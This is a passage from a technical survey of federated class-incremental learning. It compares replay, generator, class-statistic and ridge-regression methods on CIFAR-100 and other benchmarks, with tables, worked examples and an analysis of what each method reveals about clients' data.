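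The table shows the final average accuracy on CIFAR-100, with B10 in brackets. The easy setting has $\alpha = 100$ and $\rho = 0$. Strong skew means $\alpha = 0.1$, and mismatched orders mean $\rho = 1$. TagFed, GLFC and its successor LGA appeared earlier. FedCBDR replays a balanced number of old examples from each class.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Strong skew only | Mismatched orders only | Both |
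|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients train alone | 34.2 (31.8) | 26.5 (17.2) | 24.8 (22.1) | 20.7 (12.4) |
| FedAvg | 37.4 (34.5) | 29.4 (19.0) | 27.6 (23.7) | 22.7 (13.2) |
| GLFC | 50.1 (47.6) | 41.1 (33.5) | 39.9 (38.7) | 32.6 (22.5) |
| LGA | 49.7 (46.8) | 43.3 (38.6) | 44.8 (41.6) | 42.0 (34.7) |
| TagFed | 50.7 (47.9) | 44.1 (39.4) | 45.5 (42.1) | 42.8 (35.9) |
| FedCBDR | 53.9 (50.9) | 45.9 (38.3) | 41.1 (38.7) | 39.7 (31.9) |

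FedCBDR is best in the easy setting, 3.2 points ahead of TagFed. In the hardest setting, it is 3.1 points behind TagFed and also behind LGA. The order of FedCBDR and TagFed also reverses on Tiny ImageNet, where FedCBDR falls from 38.2% to 27.4% and TagFed from 36.8% to 29.4%. These leads are only one to two standard deviations across seeds, but the reversal is more credible because it occurs on both datasets. In contrast, TagFed scored below FedAvg in Tan and Liu's experiments, with task identities taken from the round number.

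A small drop in accuracy from the easy to the hardest setting isn't enough to call a method robust. TARGET had the smallest drop of the ten methods on CIFAR-100, at 7.4 points, but its accuracy in the easy setting was 32.8%, lower than FedAvg's.

Skew hurts the weakest clients more than mismatched orders do. Averaged over the ten methods, strong skew alone lowered B10 by 11.4 points, and mismatched orders alone lowered it by 8.2. Mismatched orders had the larger effect on forgetting, raising it by 11.5 points compared with 8.8 for skew. In this benchmark, the two together lowered average accuracy by 11.7 points, which is more than either did alone (7.4 and 8.6) but less than the sum of the separate drops (16.0).

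The sum of AFA and AF is the average of clients' best accuracy on each task. For FedAvg this sum is 94.6 in the easy setting and 95.5 in the hardest. Clients therefore learned new tasks about equally well in both settings, and the difference between the settings arose afterwards. The growing number of possible classes raises AF in every setting, as it does in other class-incremental tests, but the number grows at the same pace in each, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

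### Does a different order hurt by itself?

In principle, mismatched task orders could help, because old classes would remain in other clients' training data. If the 20 clients followed unrelated orders, about nine of the ten tasks would be in training somewhere at any stage, compared with one when all clients move together. If every client also took part in each round and took one step, the federation would be learning from nearly all the classes at once.

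HERO found the opposite for every method. With hardly any label skew, mismatched task orders reduced FedAvg from 37.4% to 27.6%, FedCBDR from 53.9% to 41.1% and TagFed from 50.7% to 45.5%. The large number of local steps is a likely cause. Five clients with unrelated orders would cover about four tasks in a round, and each client would make five passes over ten classes that most of the others don't have. Label skew between clients would then be extreme in each round, even though the data for any one task are evenly distributed.

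But this explanation doesn't fit the results for clients that train alone. Their accuracy fell by 9.4 points, almost as much as FedAvg's 9.8, even though they receive nothing from the other clients and so can't be affected by the order in which the others learn. Rearranging their own tasks shouldn't matter much either, since the benchmark assigns classes to tasks at random. FedAvg's drop therefore isn't good evidence of interference between clients. Some other difference between the two settings must be lowering accuracy, perhaps in how the benchmark trains or tests clients that each have their own task order.

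TagFed and LGA lost about five points from mismatched orders, while FedCBDR lost 12.8, so some methods depend much more than others on clients learning in the same order. Under HERO's protocol, a different order hurts performance by itself, but the results don't establish whether averaging is the reason.

FedAvg's 37.4% is far above what unprotected models reached on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks in the experiments described earlier, so comparisons within HERO are safer than comparisons with other papers. The benchmark also assumes that all clients move through their tasks at the same speed and eventually see all of them, which would not be true of real hospitals.

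Some benchmarks give the model outputs for all classes from the start, while others add outputs as classes arrive. HERO compares these fixed and growing output heads in a side experiment. Growing heads gave better global accuracy, while fixed heads sometimes did well on a client's own test data but not globally. This is plausible because a fixed head lets clients lower the scores of classes that no client has seen yet.

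### When clients have little memory, computing power or labelled data

Most of the methods above assume that clients can store images, train for as long as they need and label everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning*, tested a dozen methods under these assumptions, then retested five with storage, training time and labels all severely restricted. For CIFAR-100 they used ten tasks, 20 clients with moderate skew, and 20 passes over the local data in each round. Each client has about 250 images per task, so with batches of 64 it takes about 80 steps between averagings, whereas matching pooled training would require averaging after every step.

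Final accuracies for the five methods, which had to choose among all classes, were:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ample | CIFAR-10, restricted | CIFAR-100, ample | CIFAR-100, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 40.9 | 10.1 | 25.1 | 4.9 |
| FedProx | 40.1 | 10.0 | 25.2 | 4.6 |
| FedCIL | 45.4 | 7.1 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| FOT | 43.7 | 8.8 | 28.4 | 4.9 |
| FedWeIT | 41.5 | 9.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so the restricted models had learned nothing useful for the final test. FedCIL, which trains a generator of old images, had the highest score of the five on CIFAR-10 when resources were ample and the lowest on both datasets when they were restricted. Training the generator takes computing time away from training the classifier.

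Even with ample resources, specialised methods added little on CIFAR-100. The twelve methods scored between 24.0% and 28.4%, compared with 25.1% for FedAvg, so the best led by only 3.3 points. In HERO's easy setting, FedCBDR beat FedAvg by 16.5 points. However, the studies tested different methods under different conditions, and Li and colleagues ran each experiment only twice.

The study also varied the resources one at a time. Storing a few old images improved results noticeably, but beyond a certain point storing more helped little. Methods that kept real images were steadier on difficult datasets than methods that generated them. FedAvg and FOT performed better with little computing power than methods that also had to train a generator or compare their outputs with an old model's, though these more demanding methods could overtake them when computing power was ample. Labelling more of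 the data helped most when less than 70% of it was labelled.

FedWeIT and FOT normally need the task identity, so Li and colleagues changed them to choose among all classes. They concluded that such methods then lose their advantage. The results support this for FedWeIT, which scored less than a point above FedAvg on CIFAR-100 with ample resources. FOT scored highest of the twelve methods in that test, but it led the next by less than 0.1 points and used a different network because its results with the standard one were unstable.

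Restricted resources did much less damage on a set of handwritten and photographed digits in which every task has the same ten classes. FedAvg's accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 72.0%. Shared classes alone don't explain the smaller drop, because accuracy fell from 45.8% to 8.4% on Office-31, a set of office objects photographed in three ways that also keeps its classes fixed. The digits are simple and the set has more than 100,000 images, while Office-31 has fewer than 5,000, so a client training on Office-31 with few labels and little time has almost nothing to learn from.

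## Replaying old classes without sharing data

Unlike averaging, replay can restore classes whose data have disappeared from every client, because a training step on an old image raises the score of its class and compares that class with the new ones.

In a federation, the effect of replay depends on which clients have something to replay. In the earlier example with four classes at probability 0.25, A and B were old, North had patients with C and South had patients with D. If stored images of A now make up half of North's training data, North's step raises A's score by 0.25 instead of lowering it by 0.25. South has no images of A and still lowers the score by 0.25, so A's score doesn't change after averaging. B, which neither hospital replays, still drops by 0.25.

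Babakniya, Fabian and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Free Approach to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting in Federated Class Incremental Learning*, list obstacles to replaying stored examples. Clients have room for few examples, a client that leaves takes its examples with it, a client that joins late has only new classes, and privacy rules may limit how long anyone can keep data. Stored examples are also as skewed as the data they come from. When Zhang and colleagues let clients replay images drawn from the whole federation, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was much higher than when each client replayed only its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test breaks the rules of federated learning, since the server has to collect images and send them to clients.

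### Stored images and a proxy server

GLFC, the method with the entropy test for new classes, keeps up to 2,000 real images on each client. Clients train on a mixture of new and stored images with two losses of equal weight. One of them reweights the ordinary loss $L_i$ of each image $i$:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{g_i}{\bar g_i}\, L_i, \qquad g_i = 1 - p_{y_i}$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $p_{y_i}$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\bar g_i$ is the average of $g$ over the images in the same group, old or new. Suppose three new images have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for their correct classes. Their values of $g$ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so their weights are 0.33, 0.67 and 2. Two old images with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 get weights of 0.88 and 1.13. The loss therefore gives more weight to the images in each group that the model gets wrong. Since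 the weights in each group average 1, the weighting does not offset the larger number of new images.

The other loss is a form of distillation, which trains the current model to reproduce an older model's outputs. Suppose the old model was trained to recognize pneumonia and tuberculosis, and assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 on a COVID-19 patient's scan. GLFC's training target for the three classes is then (0.7, 0.1, 1), where the 1 is the COVID-19 label. These are separate yes-or-no probabilities, so they needn't add up to one. Ordinary distillation would use only the first two numbers. By including the new class, GLFC's target also captures the resemblance between COVID-19 and pneumonia.

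Distillation is only as good as the old model, and the global model's accuracy varies from round to round with the clients that take part. A client could test the candidates only on its own classes. Dong and colleagues therefore add a proxy server that chooses for everyone:

1. A client that detects new classes picks one image for each, the one whose features are closest to the class average. It distorts the image, runs it through a small four-layer network and sends the resulting gradient to the proxy.
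2. The proxy starts from random noise and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one it received. The result is an approximate copy of the distorted image.
3. In every later round of the task, the proxy tests the global model on these copies and keeps the best version so far.
4. In the next task, clients use that version as the old model for distillation.

The copies show only the classes that are new in the current task, so the test can't reveal that a model has forgotten earlier ones.

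Dong and colleagues tested GLFC on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with the growing federation described earlier, which started with 30 clients. Each client that trained in a round made 20 passes over its data. GLFC's average incremental accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 51.8% for iCaRL with federated training and 61.5% for the best of the six methods they adapted. These averages include the first task, where nearly every method scores close to 90%. After the last task, accuracy was 50.0% for GLFC, 36.7% for iCaRL and 46.3% for the best adapted method.

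Removing the proxy server lowered average accuracy to 64.6%, and replacing the distillation loss with iCaRL's lowered it to 65.8%. Without the reweighting, the ten reported accuracies average 64.7%, although the paper gives their average as 60.1%. Each part added only one or two points on CIFAR-100. On 100 ImageNet classes, the distillation loss added 9.7 points and the proxy server added 4.2.

The thirty clients in this experiment could store 2,000 images each, or 60,000 in total, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. If each image had belonged to only one client, most clients could have kept every image they had seen. But in a version with five tasks, raising the limit from 1,500 to 2,000 images increased average accuracy from 56.1% to 58.1%, so different clients probably held copies of the same images. Hospitals have different patients, so they would have less to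 replay.

LGA, from *No One Left Behind*, keeps this structure but changes three parts. Its reweighting and distillation account for a model forgetting some old classes faster than others, and its proxy server makes altered versions of the reconstructed images to get a more reliable test. Nguyen and colleagues compared LGA and GLFC in HERO. The two were almost level in the easy setting, but LGA was nine points ahead in the hardest.

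The proxy server is the most disputed part of both methods because it reconstructs images of patients, though distorted ones, from gradients. Babakniya and colleagues warn that sharing perturbed private data may create further privacy problems. Yoo and Park (2024) object in *Federated Class Incremental Learning: A Pseudo Feature Based Approach Without Exemplars* that such methods in effect let clients share data and that the extra server adds communication.

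Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker who stole both the gradients and the small network would recover only a distorted image, which would reveal little useful information. To distort an image, the client adds random noise to its features and then changes its pixels to lower the model's loss. The evidence for this claim is a set of example pictures that look different from the originals, but that difference doesn't limit what someone could infer from them. The proxy also already has both the gradients and the network, so it wouldn't need to steal them.

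### Condensed images

A client with room for 100 images can keep ten for each of ten classes, but only one each for 100 classes. ECoral, introduced in *Exemplar-condensed Federated Class-incremental Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), aims to put more information into each image. It treats the pixels as trainable numbers and adjusts them until the gradient of the loss on a few synthetic images is close to the gradient on the real ones. A training step on the small set then changes the model in nearly the same way as a step on the full data. Clients also share a small generative model of features, which gives each client some information about classes missing from its own data.

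On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 100 images per client, ECoral averaged 49.2% accuracy and iCaRL averaged 43.9%. After the last task, ECoral's accuracy was 28.0% and iCaRL's was 21.8%. ECoral also had the higher average on Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a set of 256 object classes, but iCaRL's accuracy after the last task was about two points higher. On harder data, real images may therefore preserve accuracy over successive tasks better than condensed ones. ECoral's memory also includes some original images, so it doesn't remove the need to keep patient records.

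In *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, Kang, Tu and Lee (2026) move replay to the server. In their method, ReSCENE, clients upload synthetic images instead of model updates. In each round, a client adjusts a few images per class until their average features and average scores match those of its real images. The server trains the global model on all the images it has received, including those from earlier tasks. The server therefore still has a client's synthetic images after the client leaves, and its memory covers every class that any client has held.

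Later images are better because clients make them with a better model. At the end of each task, the server therefore selects images whose average features are close to the average for the latest rounds. On Tiny ImageNet, this selection improved accuracy by up to 6.1 points over keeping every image.

ReSCENE needed as little as 11% of the client computation of federated averaging, and its uploads were up to 179 times smaller than a model update. It beat eight other methods in all nine combinations of dataset and skew, and in one case it led the best of them by 31.1 points. However, the server's budget is large, at 1,000 synthetic images per class, which is twice the number of real training images per class in CIFAR-100.

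By default, the synthetic images start as copies of real ones, and Kang and colleagues state that this version has no formal privacy guarantee. If a hospital has fewer scans of a rare disease than the required number of synthetic images, it makes only one synthetic image per scan. When those images start as copies of the scans, the real and synthetic averages already match and the loss is zero, so training changes nothing and the hospital uploads the scans themselves.

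Another version by Kang and colleagues starts from random noise and adds noise during training. It satisfies *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one image can affect the probability that the client sends a given output.

### Images generated from the global model

TARGET and MFCL, both from 2023, need no stored images at all. Each trains a *generator*, a network that turns random noise into images, using only the global model. In TARGET the server does this at the end of every task:

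1. It freezes the global model as a *teacher* and creates a generator and a second classifier, the *student*.
2. The generator produces a batch of images, and each gets a random old class as its label. The loss is low when the teacher assigns the images to those classes.
3. That alone would produce easy images, far from the boundaries between classes. Another term therefore favours images that the teacher and the student classify differently.
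4. A further term makes the images resemble real data inside the network. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that their inputs had during training. The generator's images have to produce similar values.
5. The server saves the images, trains the student to copy the teacher on them, and goes back to step 2. If the student becomes nearly as accurate as the teacher, the images carry most of what the teacher has learned.
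6. The server sends the saved images to the clients and discards the generator and the student.

Clients then train on their new images with the ordinary loss. On the synthetic images, a distillation term with weight $\alpha$ keeps the current model close to the old one. With CIFAR-100 split into two halves, $\alpha = 3$ gave 28.3% accuracy on the old half and 62.5% on the new one, while $\alpha = 25$ gave 66.0% and 29.3%. The best average, 51.9%, came at $\alpha = 15$.

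With five tasks and classes evenly mixed across clients, TARGET reached a final accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 30.6% for a federated version of Learning without Forgetting. With ten tasks, the accuracies were 24.8% and 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues also found that replaying 2,000 generated images worked about as well as iCaRL with 1,000 stored real images, and that iCaRL with 2,000 was better.

MFCL (Babakniya and colleagues) sends clients the generator itself and uses no student model. One term in the generator's loss encourages batches whose average prediction is spread evenly over all old classes, and another encourages images in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. Clients can generate images of classes they have never held, which helps both new clients and those with skewed data.

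Generated images look different from real ones. A network trained without restrictions on real new images and synthetic old ones can learn to separate old classes from new ones by whether an image looks synthetic, which doesn't help at test time, when the old images are real. MFCL uses three losses to avoid this. The ordinary loss covers only the new classes. A second loss compares old and new classes but updates only the head. A third keeps the features close to those of the old model, especially the features that the old head relied on.

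The tests used 50 clients, five per round, with CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and moderate skew. These are averages over the accuracies after each task:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 22.3 |
| Federated averaging, generated images treated as real | 25.7 |
| MFCL with the ordinary loss over all classes | 26.8 |
| MFCL without the loss that preserves features | 30.9 |
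| MFCL without the loss that compares old and new classes | 37.3 |
| MFCL | 45.0 |
| Clients keep all their old data | 67.1 |

Adding MFCL's generator to federated averaging raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. Most of MFCL's improvement came from how clients trained on the generated images. The generator added about 330 seconds of server time per task, and a client's round took 3.7 seconds instead of 1.2.

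The privacy argument for this approach is stronger than the one for GLFC. The server makes the generator from the global model, which every client in federated averaging already receives, so the generator can't contain more information about the patients than that model does. The server also needs only the combined update, so it can use secure aggregation. Babakniya and colleagues add that the synthetic images resemble no particular training image, but this is weaker evidence because a model can leak information in less visible ways.

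LANDER, from Tran, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Enhanced Data-free Approach for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, addresses the poor quality of many generated images. After ordinary training, the images that a model confidently calls "dog" are scattered widely in its feature space, and some of them show cats. LANDER gives every class a fixed anchor. A pretrained language model turns a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" into a vector $e_y$, and during training clients keep the features $f$ of dog images near it:

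$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert e_y - W f \rVert^2 - r\big)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix that converts features to the anchor's dimensions, and $r$ sets how far they can be from the anchor without penalty. With $r = 1$, an image at a squared distance of 0.8 has no penalty and one at 1.5 has a penalty of 0.5. Without this tolerance, a client with only a few images of a class could map them all exactly to the anchor, and similar classes would lose their natural differences. The generator then starts from the anchors instead of pure noise.

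The results depend on whether the network is pretrained. When Cha and colleagues ran paired tests without the task identity, LANDER was 6.3 points ahead of TARGET with a network trained from scratch and 20.1 points behind with a pretrained one. LANDER also requires the federation to share class names, so a hospital with a new disease has to disclose it.

### A mean and a spread for each class

Replay doesn't have to go back to images. *When Generator Replay Degrades* proposes PRO, short for projected rehearsal orchestration, in June 2026. Its network has an encoder, which turns an input into a feature vector $u$, followed by a small trainable *adapter* and the head. For each class $y$, the server stores the mean $\mu_y$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_y$ of each feature, along with the number of examples. Clients create stand-ins for old images, called *pseudo-features*, by drawing random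 numbers $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

$$\tilde u = \mu_y + \gamma\, \sigma_y \odot \epsilon$$

Suppose a class has mean (2, −1) and standard deviations (0.5, 1). With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, a draw of (1.2, −0.4) gives the pseudo-feature (2.06, −1.04). The client mixes pseudo-features with the features of its real new images, in equal numbers per class, and trains the adapter and the head on both. Because the pseudo-features go in before the adapter, old classes help train it. Inserting them after the adapter reduced accuracy from 43.3% for PRO to 38.6%.

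The small $\gamma$ makes the pseudo-features ten times less spread out than real ones. This looks like the problem that Lanzillotta and colleagues found with small replay buffers, where many boundaries separate tight clusters perfectly but cut through the real classes.

The stored means also go out of date, because the encoder keeps learning for the first two rounds of each task. PRO-MAX estimates how they should move by having each client record the features of 128 current images before and after its training. For each old class, the client averages the shifts of the five images that were closest to the class mean, giving closer images more weight. If two such images have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and move by (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the average shift is (0.4, 0.1), and the mean (2, −1) becomes (2.4, −0.9). The server then combines the clients' estimates, giving more weight to clients with closer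 images.

The correction assumes that an old class moves as its nearest new neighbours do. The paper acknowledges that it fails when an old class has no reliable neighbours. The weights are relative, so even if every client's images are far from the old class, the nearest ones still determine the correction.

Yoo and Park's method, FCLPF, avoids drift by freezing the backbone after the first task. It also doesn't need to store the spread of each old class, because it uses the spread of a similar new class. Suppose an old class has mean (2, −1) and the most similar new class has mean (1, 0). Adding the difference, (1, −1), to the features of a real image of the new class, say (1.3, −0.2), gives a pseudo-feature of (2.3, −1.2) for the old class. FCLPF also keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the main directions in which the class means vary.

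On CIFAR-100 with 50 clients, FCLPF averaged 51.9% accuracy and MFCL 47.7% when the first task had 50 classes and the other 50 came in five steps. When the first task had 40 classes and the other 60 came in 20 steps, they averaged 49.3% and 37.1%. Such large first tasks favour a frozen backbone. After the first task, FCLPF clients exchange only the head and the class means, so each round needs very little communication.

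### When a poorly learned task spoils the replay

A generator can reproduce only what the global model has learned. If few hospitals have data for a disease, the model learns it badly, the generated images of it are poor, and clients train on those images in every later task. *When Generator Replay Degrades* argues that this makes generated replay fragile when clients differ.

Its main comparison used CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 20 clients, ten of which trained in each round. In the uneven setting, only 40% of the clients had data for any given task, each of those clients had half of the task's classes, and clients saw the tasks in different orders. TARGET, MFCL and FedCBDR could replay 100 samples per old class in each pass over the data, while PRO could replay 20. Communication is measured relative to federated averaging.

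| Method | Even setting, final accuracy (%) | Uneven setting, final accuracy (%) | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 10.8 | 7.9 | 1.00 |
| TARGET | 43.2 | 27.9 | 2.80 |
| MFCL | 44.0 | 29.4 | 3.00 |
| FedCBDR (stored images) | 45.8 | 39.0 | 2.80 |
| PRO | 43.9 | 43.3 | 1.12 |
| PRO-MAX | 46.7 | 46.1 | 1.16 |

The generators lost about 15 points in the uneven setting and FedCBDR lost 6.8, although their replay budgets hadn't changed. PRO and PRO-MAX lost less than a point, which is unusually little. By comparison, the steadiest of ten methods in HERO lost 7.4 points between the easiest and hardest settings. The PRO and PRO-MAX result should be checked on a benchmark that their developers didn't design.

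The stress test weakened only the fourth task, by giving it fewer clients, fewer examples or less training. The table gives the accuracy on that task immediately after training, the distance between the features of its replayed and real samples, and the loss of accuracy on later tasks compared with a run in which the fourth task was not weakened.

| Method | Accuracy on the weak task (%) | Distance from real samples | Drop on later tasks (points) |
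|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET | 36.5 | 0.19 | 13.4 |
| MFCL | 37.9 | 0.17 | 11.9 |
| FedCBDR | 47.4 | 0.12 | 6.4 |
| PRO | 52.8 | 0.08 | 3.2 |
| PRO-MAX | 55.6 | 0.06 | 1.9 |

The pattern fits the argument and also holds within each method, where runs whose replayed samples were further from real ones had larger drops afterwards. The paper calls this analysis causal, but weakening a task more could increase both the distance and the drop without one causing the other. A direct test would keep the weakened model and replace only its replayed samples with good ones.

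The paper's final accuracies for the stress test match those of the main comparison to two decimals, but a drop of 13.4 points on six of the ten tasks should have lowered TARGET's final average by about eight points. Either the stress test's final accuracies come from the main runs or the main runs already included the weakened task.

PRO works less well when its encoder is poorly trained because, as the paper acknowledges, the class means become noisy. Without the unlabelled warm-up training that every method received before the first task, accuracy in the uneven setting fell to 37.8%. Because it stores features instead of images, PRO doesn't depend on the type of data. On news articles in the uneven setting, PRO-MAX reached 81.6%, compared with 73.3% for a federated method designed for text.

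### What each kind of memory discloses, costs and assumes

| Memory | What clients send, apart from model updates | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images (GLFC, LGA) | Gradients of one distorted image per new class | Storage on every client | Clients may keep records and remain in the federation |
| Condensed images on clients (ECoral) | Parameters of a shared feature generator | Extra computation on clients | A few synthetic images can represent a class |
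| Condensed images on the server (ReSCENE) | Synthetic images in every round, in place of model updates | Storage and training on the server | Each client has enough images per class to hide individuals, or accepts added noise |
| Generated images (TARGET, MFCL) | Nothing | Training a generator after each task, and longer client rounds | The global model has learned every old class well |
| Class statistics (PRO, FCLPF) | Class means, with spreads and counts in PRO | Very little | Features stay still or drift predictably |

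Stored feature vectors, as in the chest X-ray simulation, take less space than images, but there is one for each patient, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct an input from its features. A class mean over many patients is safer, but not when a hospital has only one case of that class.

If hospitals have to delete their records after each period, they can't store images and can only use generated images or class statistics. Generated images disclose less, provided that enough hospitals have data for every disease. Where some diseases are rare or reach the hospitals at different times, the evidence so far favours class statistics, but these reveal to the server which hospital has data on which disease.

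## Fixed features and classifiers computed from shared statistics

If the backbone never changes, a few statistics summed over the data determine the best linear head exactly. Clients can compute these sums in one pass over their data, and the server can turn them into a classifier without replay or further training rounds.

### Ridge regression on fixed features

Let $h_i$ be the feature vector of example $i$, and let $y_i$ be a vector with a 1 for the example's class and a 0 for every other class. *Ridge regression* chooses the weight matrix $W$, with one column per class, that minimises

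$$\sum_i \lVert W^\top h_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} M, \qquad G = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad M = \sum_i h_i y_i^\top$$

Each entry of $G$ is the product of two features summed over the samples, so $G$ contains no labels. Column $k$ of $M$ is the sum of the feature vectors of class $k$. Squared error replaces cross-entropy because cross-entropy has no closed-form solution. *AFCL* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two losses typically give comparable accuracy.

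$G$ and $M$ are *sufficient statistics*, meaning sums that determine the classifier exactly, so that the data themselves are not needed. Since both are sums over examples, the server can add them up over clients and over tasks in any order:

$$G = \sum_{\text{tasks}} \sum_{\text{clients}} G_{\text{client, task}}$$

A new class adds a column to $M$, and a returning class adds to its existing column. Tang and colleagues treat each new batch of data at an old client as a new client, because the formula is the same for both.

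The four points from the earlier example, which a model with perfectly protected weights got all wrong, show what this achieves. The points of task 1 are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), those of task 2 are (0, −2) and (−3, −2), and $\lambda$ is 0:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \frac{1}{74}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & -6 \\ -6 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

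With one point per class, the columns of $M$ are the points themselves. Multiplying them by $G^{-1}$ gives the weight vectors (−16, 17), (4, 5), (12, −22) and (−18, −4), each divided by 74, and these scores:

| Point | True class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | A | **0.45** | 0.01 | −0.46 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1) | B | 0.01 | **0.12** | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| (0, −2) | C | −0.46 | −0.14 | **0.59** | 0.11 |
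| (−3, −2) | D | 0.19 | −0.30 | 0.11 | **0.84** |

The classifier gets all four points right without the task identity, although no client ever held an old point and a new one together. It can compare A with D because of $G$. The point of class A is an example of "not D", so its target for D is 0 and it adds nothing to D's column of $M$, but its features are already in $G$. Learning the new classes also changes the vectors for the old ones. Task 2 changed the vector for A from (−0.5, 0.5) to (−0.22, 0.23) without any image of A. This is consistent with the argument of Lesort and colleagues, because $G$ and $M$ contain information about the inputs.

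The missing comparison therefore needs no old data, provided that the features stay the same. Tang and colleagues confirmed this with a ResNet-18 they had pretrained and frozen. They split CIFAR-100 among five clients in five or ten tasks, with two levels of strong label skew, and their method AFCL reached 58.56% accuracy in all four cases. The best competing method, which replays old data, fell from 44.9% in the easiest case to 27.3% in the hardest. In practice, rounding makes the match with pooled training slightly inexact. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) reports very small but non-zero differences between the federated and centralised weights with 10, 50 and 100 clients.

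### Sending a large matrix

Ridge regression draws linear boundaries, and adding features helps it separate classes. *Enhancing Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Spatial-Temporal Statistics Aggregation* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces STSA, which adds features for this purpose. The clients train the backbone together on task 1, then freeze it. A fixed random layer turns its 512 features into 5,000 by multiplying them by a random matrix and setting negative results to zero. From then on, the clients upload only $G$ and $M$, once per task.

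$G$ now has 25 million entries. With STSA, each client uploads 956 MB over ten tasks, compared with 79,048 MB for LANDER, which replays generated images. The work after the first task took less than three minutes with STSA and more than ten hours with LANDER.

In a variant called STSA-E, clients send only the class sums and the number of images behind each, and the server estimates $G$ from them. If a class's images follow the same distribution at every client, the clients' averages for that class differ only by chance, so the server can use the size of these differences to estimate how much individual images vary. This assumption would fail for hospitals with different scanners, because the scanners would also affect their averages. The estimate improves with the number of clients, so with only five clients, Guan and colleagues split each client's data into 50 parts and sent separate sums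 for each. The upload still fell to 95 MB, and accuracy stayed within a point of STSA's in nearly all tests.

Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *FedRAN*, compress $G$ instead of estimating it. At 10,000 features, they calculate, one client's $G$ takes up about 400 MB per task. But $G$ is also a sum over directions in feature space,

$$G = \sum_j s_j^2\, v_j v_j^\top,$$

where $s_j$ measures how strongly the client's images vary along the direction $v_j$. The client sends $M$ in full but only the strongest directions of $G$. The server merges the clients' directions with those of earlier tasks and again drops the weakest. The error in $G$ is at most the sum of the largest $s_j^2$ left out at each step, so a larger upload buys a closer match to the exact classifier.

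They tested FedRAN with five clients and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The benchmarks were CIFAR-100 in five tasks, ImageNet-R in ten, and VTAB, a 50-class mixture of natural, medical and satellite images, in five. This table shows the results under the strongest label skew:

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Final accuracy (%)* | | | |
| TARGET | 30.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| STSA-E | 64.2 | 46.5 | 86.6 |
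| FedRAN | 67.3 | 48.0 | 88.2 |
| *Largest upload per client and task (MB)* | | | |
| TARGET | 4,284 | 4,306 | 4,277 |
| STSA-E | 195 | 389 | 97 |
| FedRAN | 134 | 141 | 35 |

With milder skew, FedRAN's lead over STSA-E shrank to 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet-R. How much communication FedRAN saves depends on how STSA-E's upload is counted. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, STSA-E sent about 9.5 MB per task, a twentieth of the 195 MB in this table. Their clients send sums only for the current task's classes, but the table's uploads for STSA-E grow in proportion to the total number of classes in each benchmark (100, 200 and 50). With Guan and colleagues' settings, a CIFAR-100 task of 20 classes would need about 19 MB, much less than FedRAN's 134 MB.

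FedRAN can also use unlabelled images, which would matter in hospitals where few scans have a diagnosis. Each client averages the features of its labelled images in each class, then gives an unlabelled image the label of the class with the most similar average, if the similarity is high enough. When only 20% of the images had labels, this raised average accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, 6.6 on ImageNet-R and 5.8 on VTAB.

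### What the sums reveal

In the four-point example, the columns of $M$ are the data. The same is true in a federation whenever a client has only one example of a class, as with the class averages described earlier. A random layer hides little, because the server and the clients share it.

Tang and colleagues write that nobody can infer a client's data from its uploads. Their clients send the local classifier $W_k$ and the matrix $R_k = G_k + \lambda I$ instead of $M_k$. But $W_k$ is $R_k^{-1} M_k$, so the server recovers the class sums with one multiplication:

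$$R_k W_k = M_k$$

Guan and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from such sums. They gave a client three images of apples and tried to reconstruct one of them. The features of a single image gave a clear picture, but the sums over all three gave only irregular patches of colour. This is reassuring for classes with many images at each client, but the test doesn't cover STSA-E with split data, where a sum can include fewer than three images. If CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class are split among five clients with 50 parts each, an average class sum covers two images.

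Secure aggregation suits plain STSA well because the server needs only the totals over all clients. STSA-E and FedRAN upload less but lose this protection, because STSA-E has to compare the clients' class sums with one another and FedRAN has to merge each client's directions separately. For a federation of a few hospitals with rare diseases, the protection may justify plain STSA's larger upload.

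### FedIAL and the missing evidence about old classes

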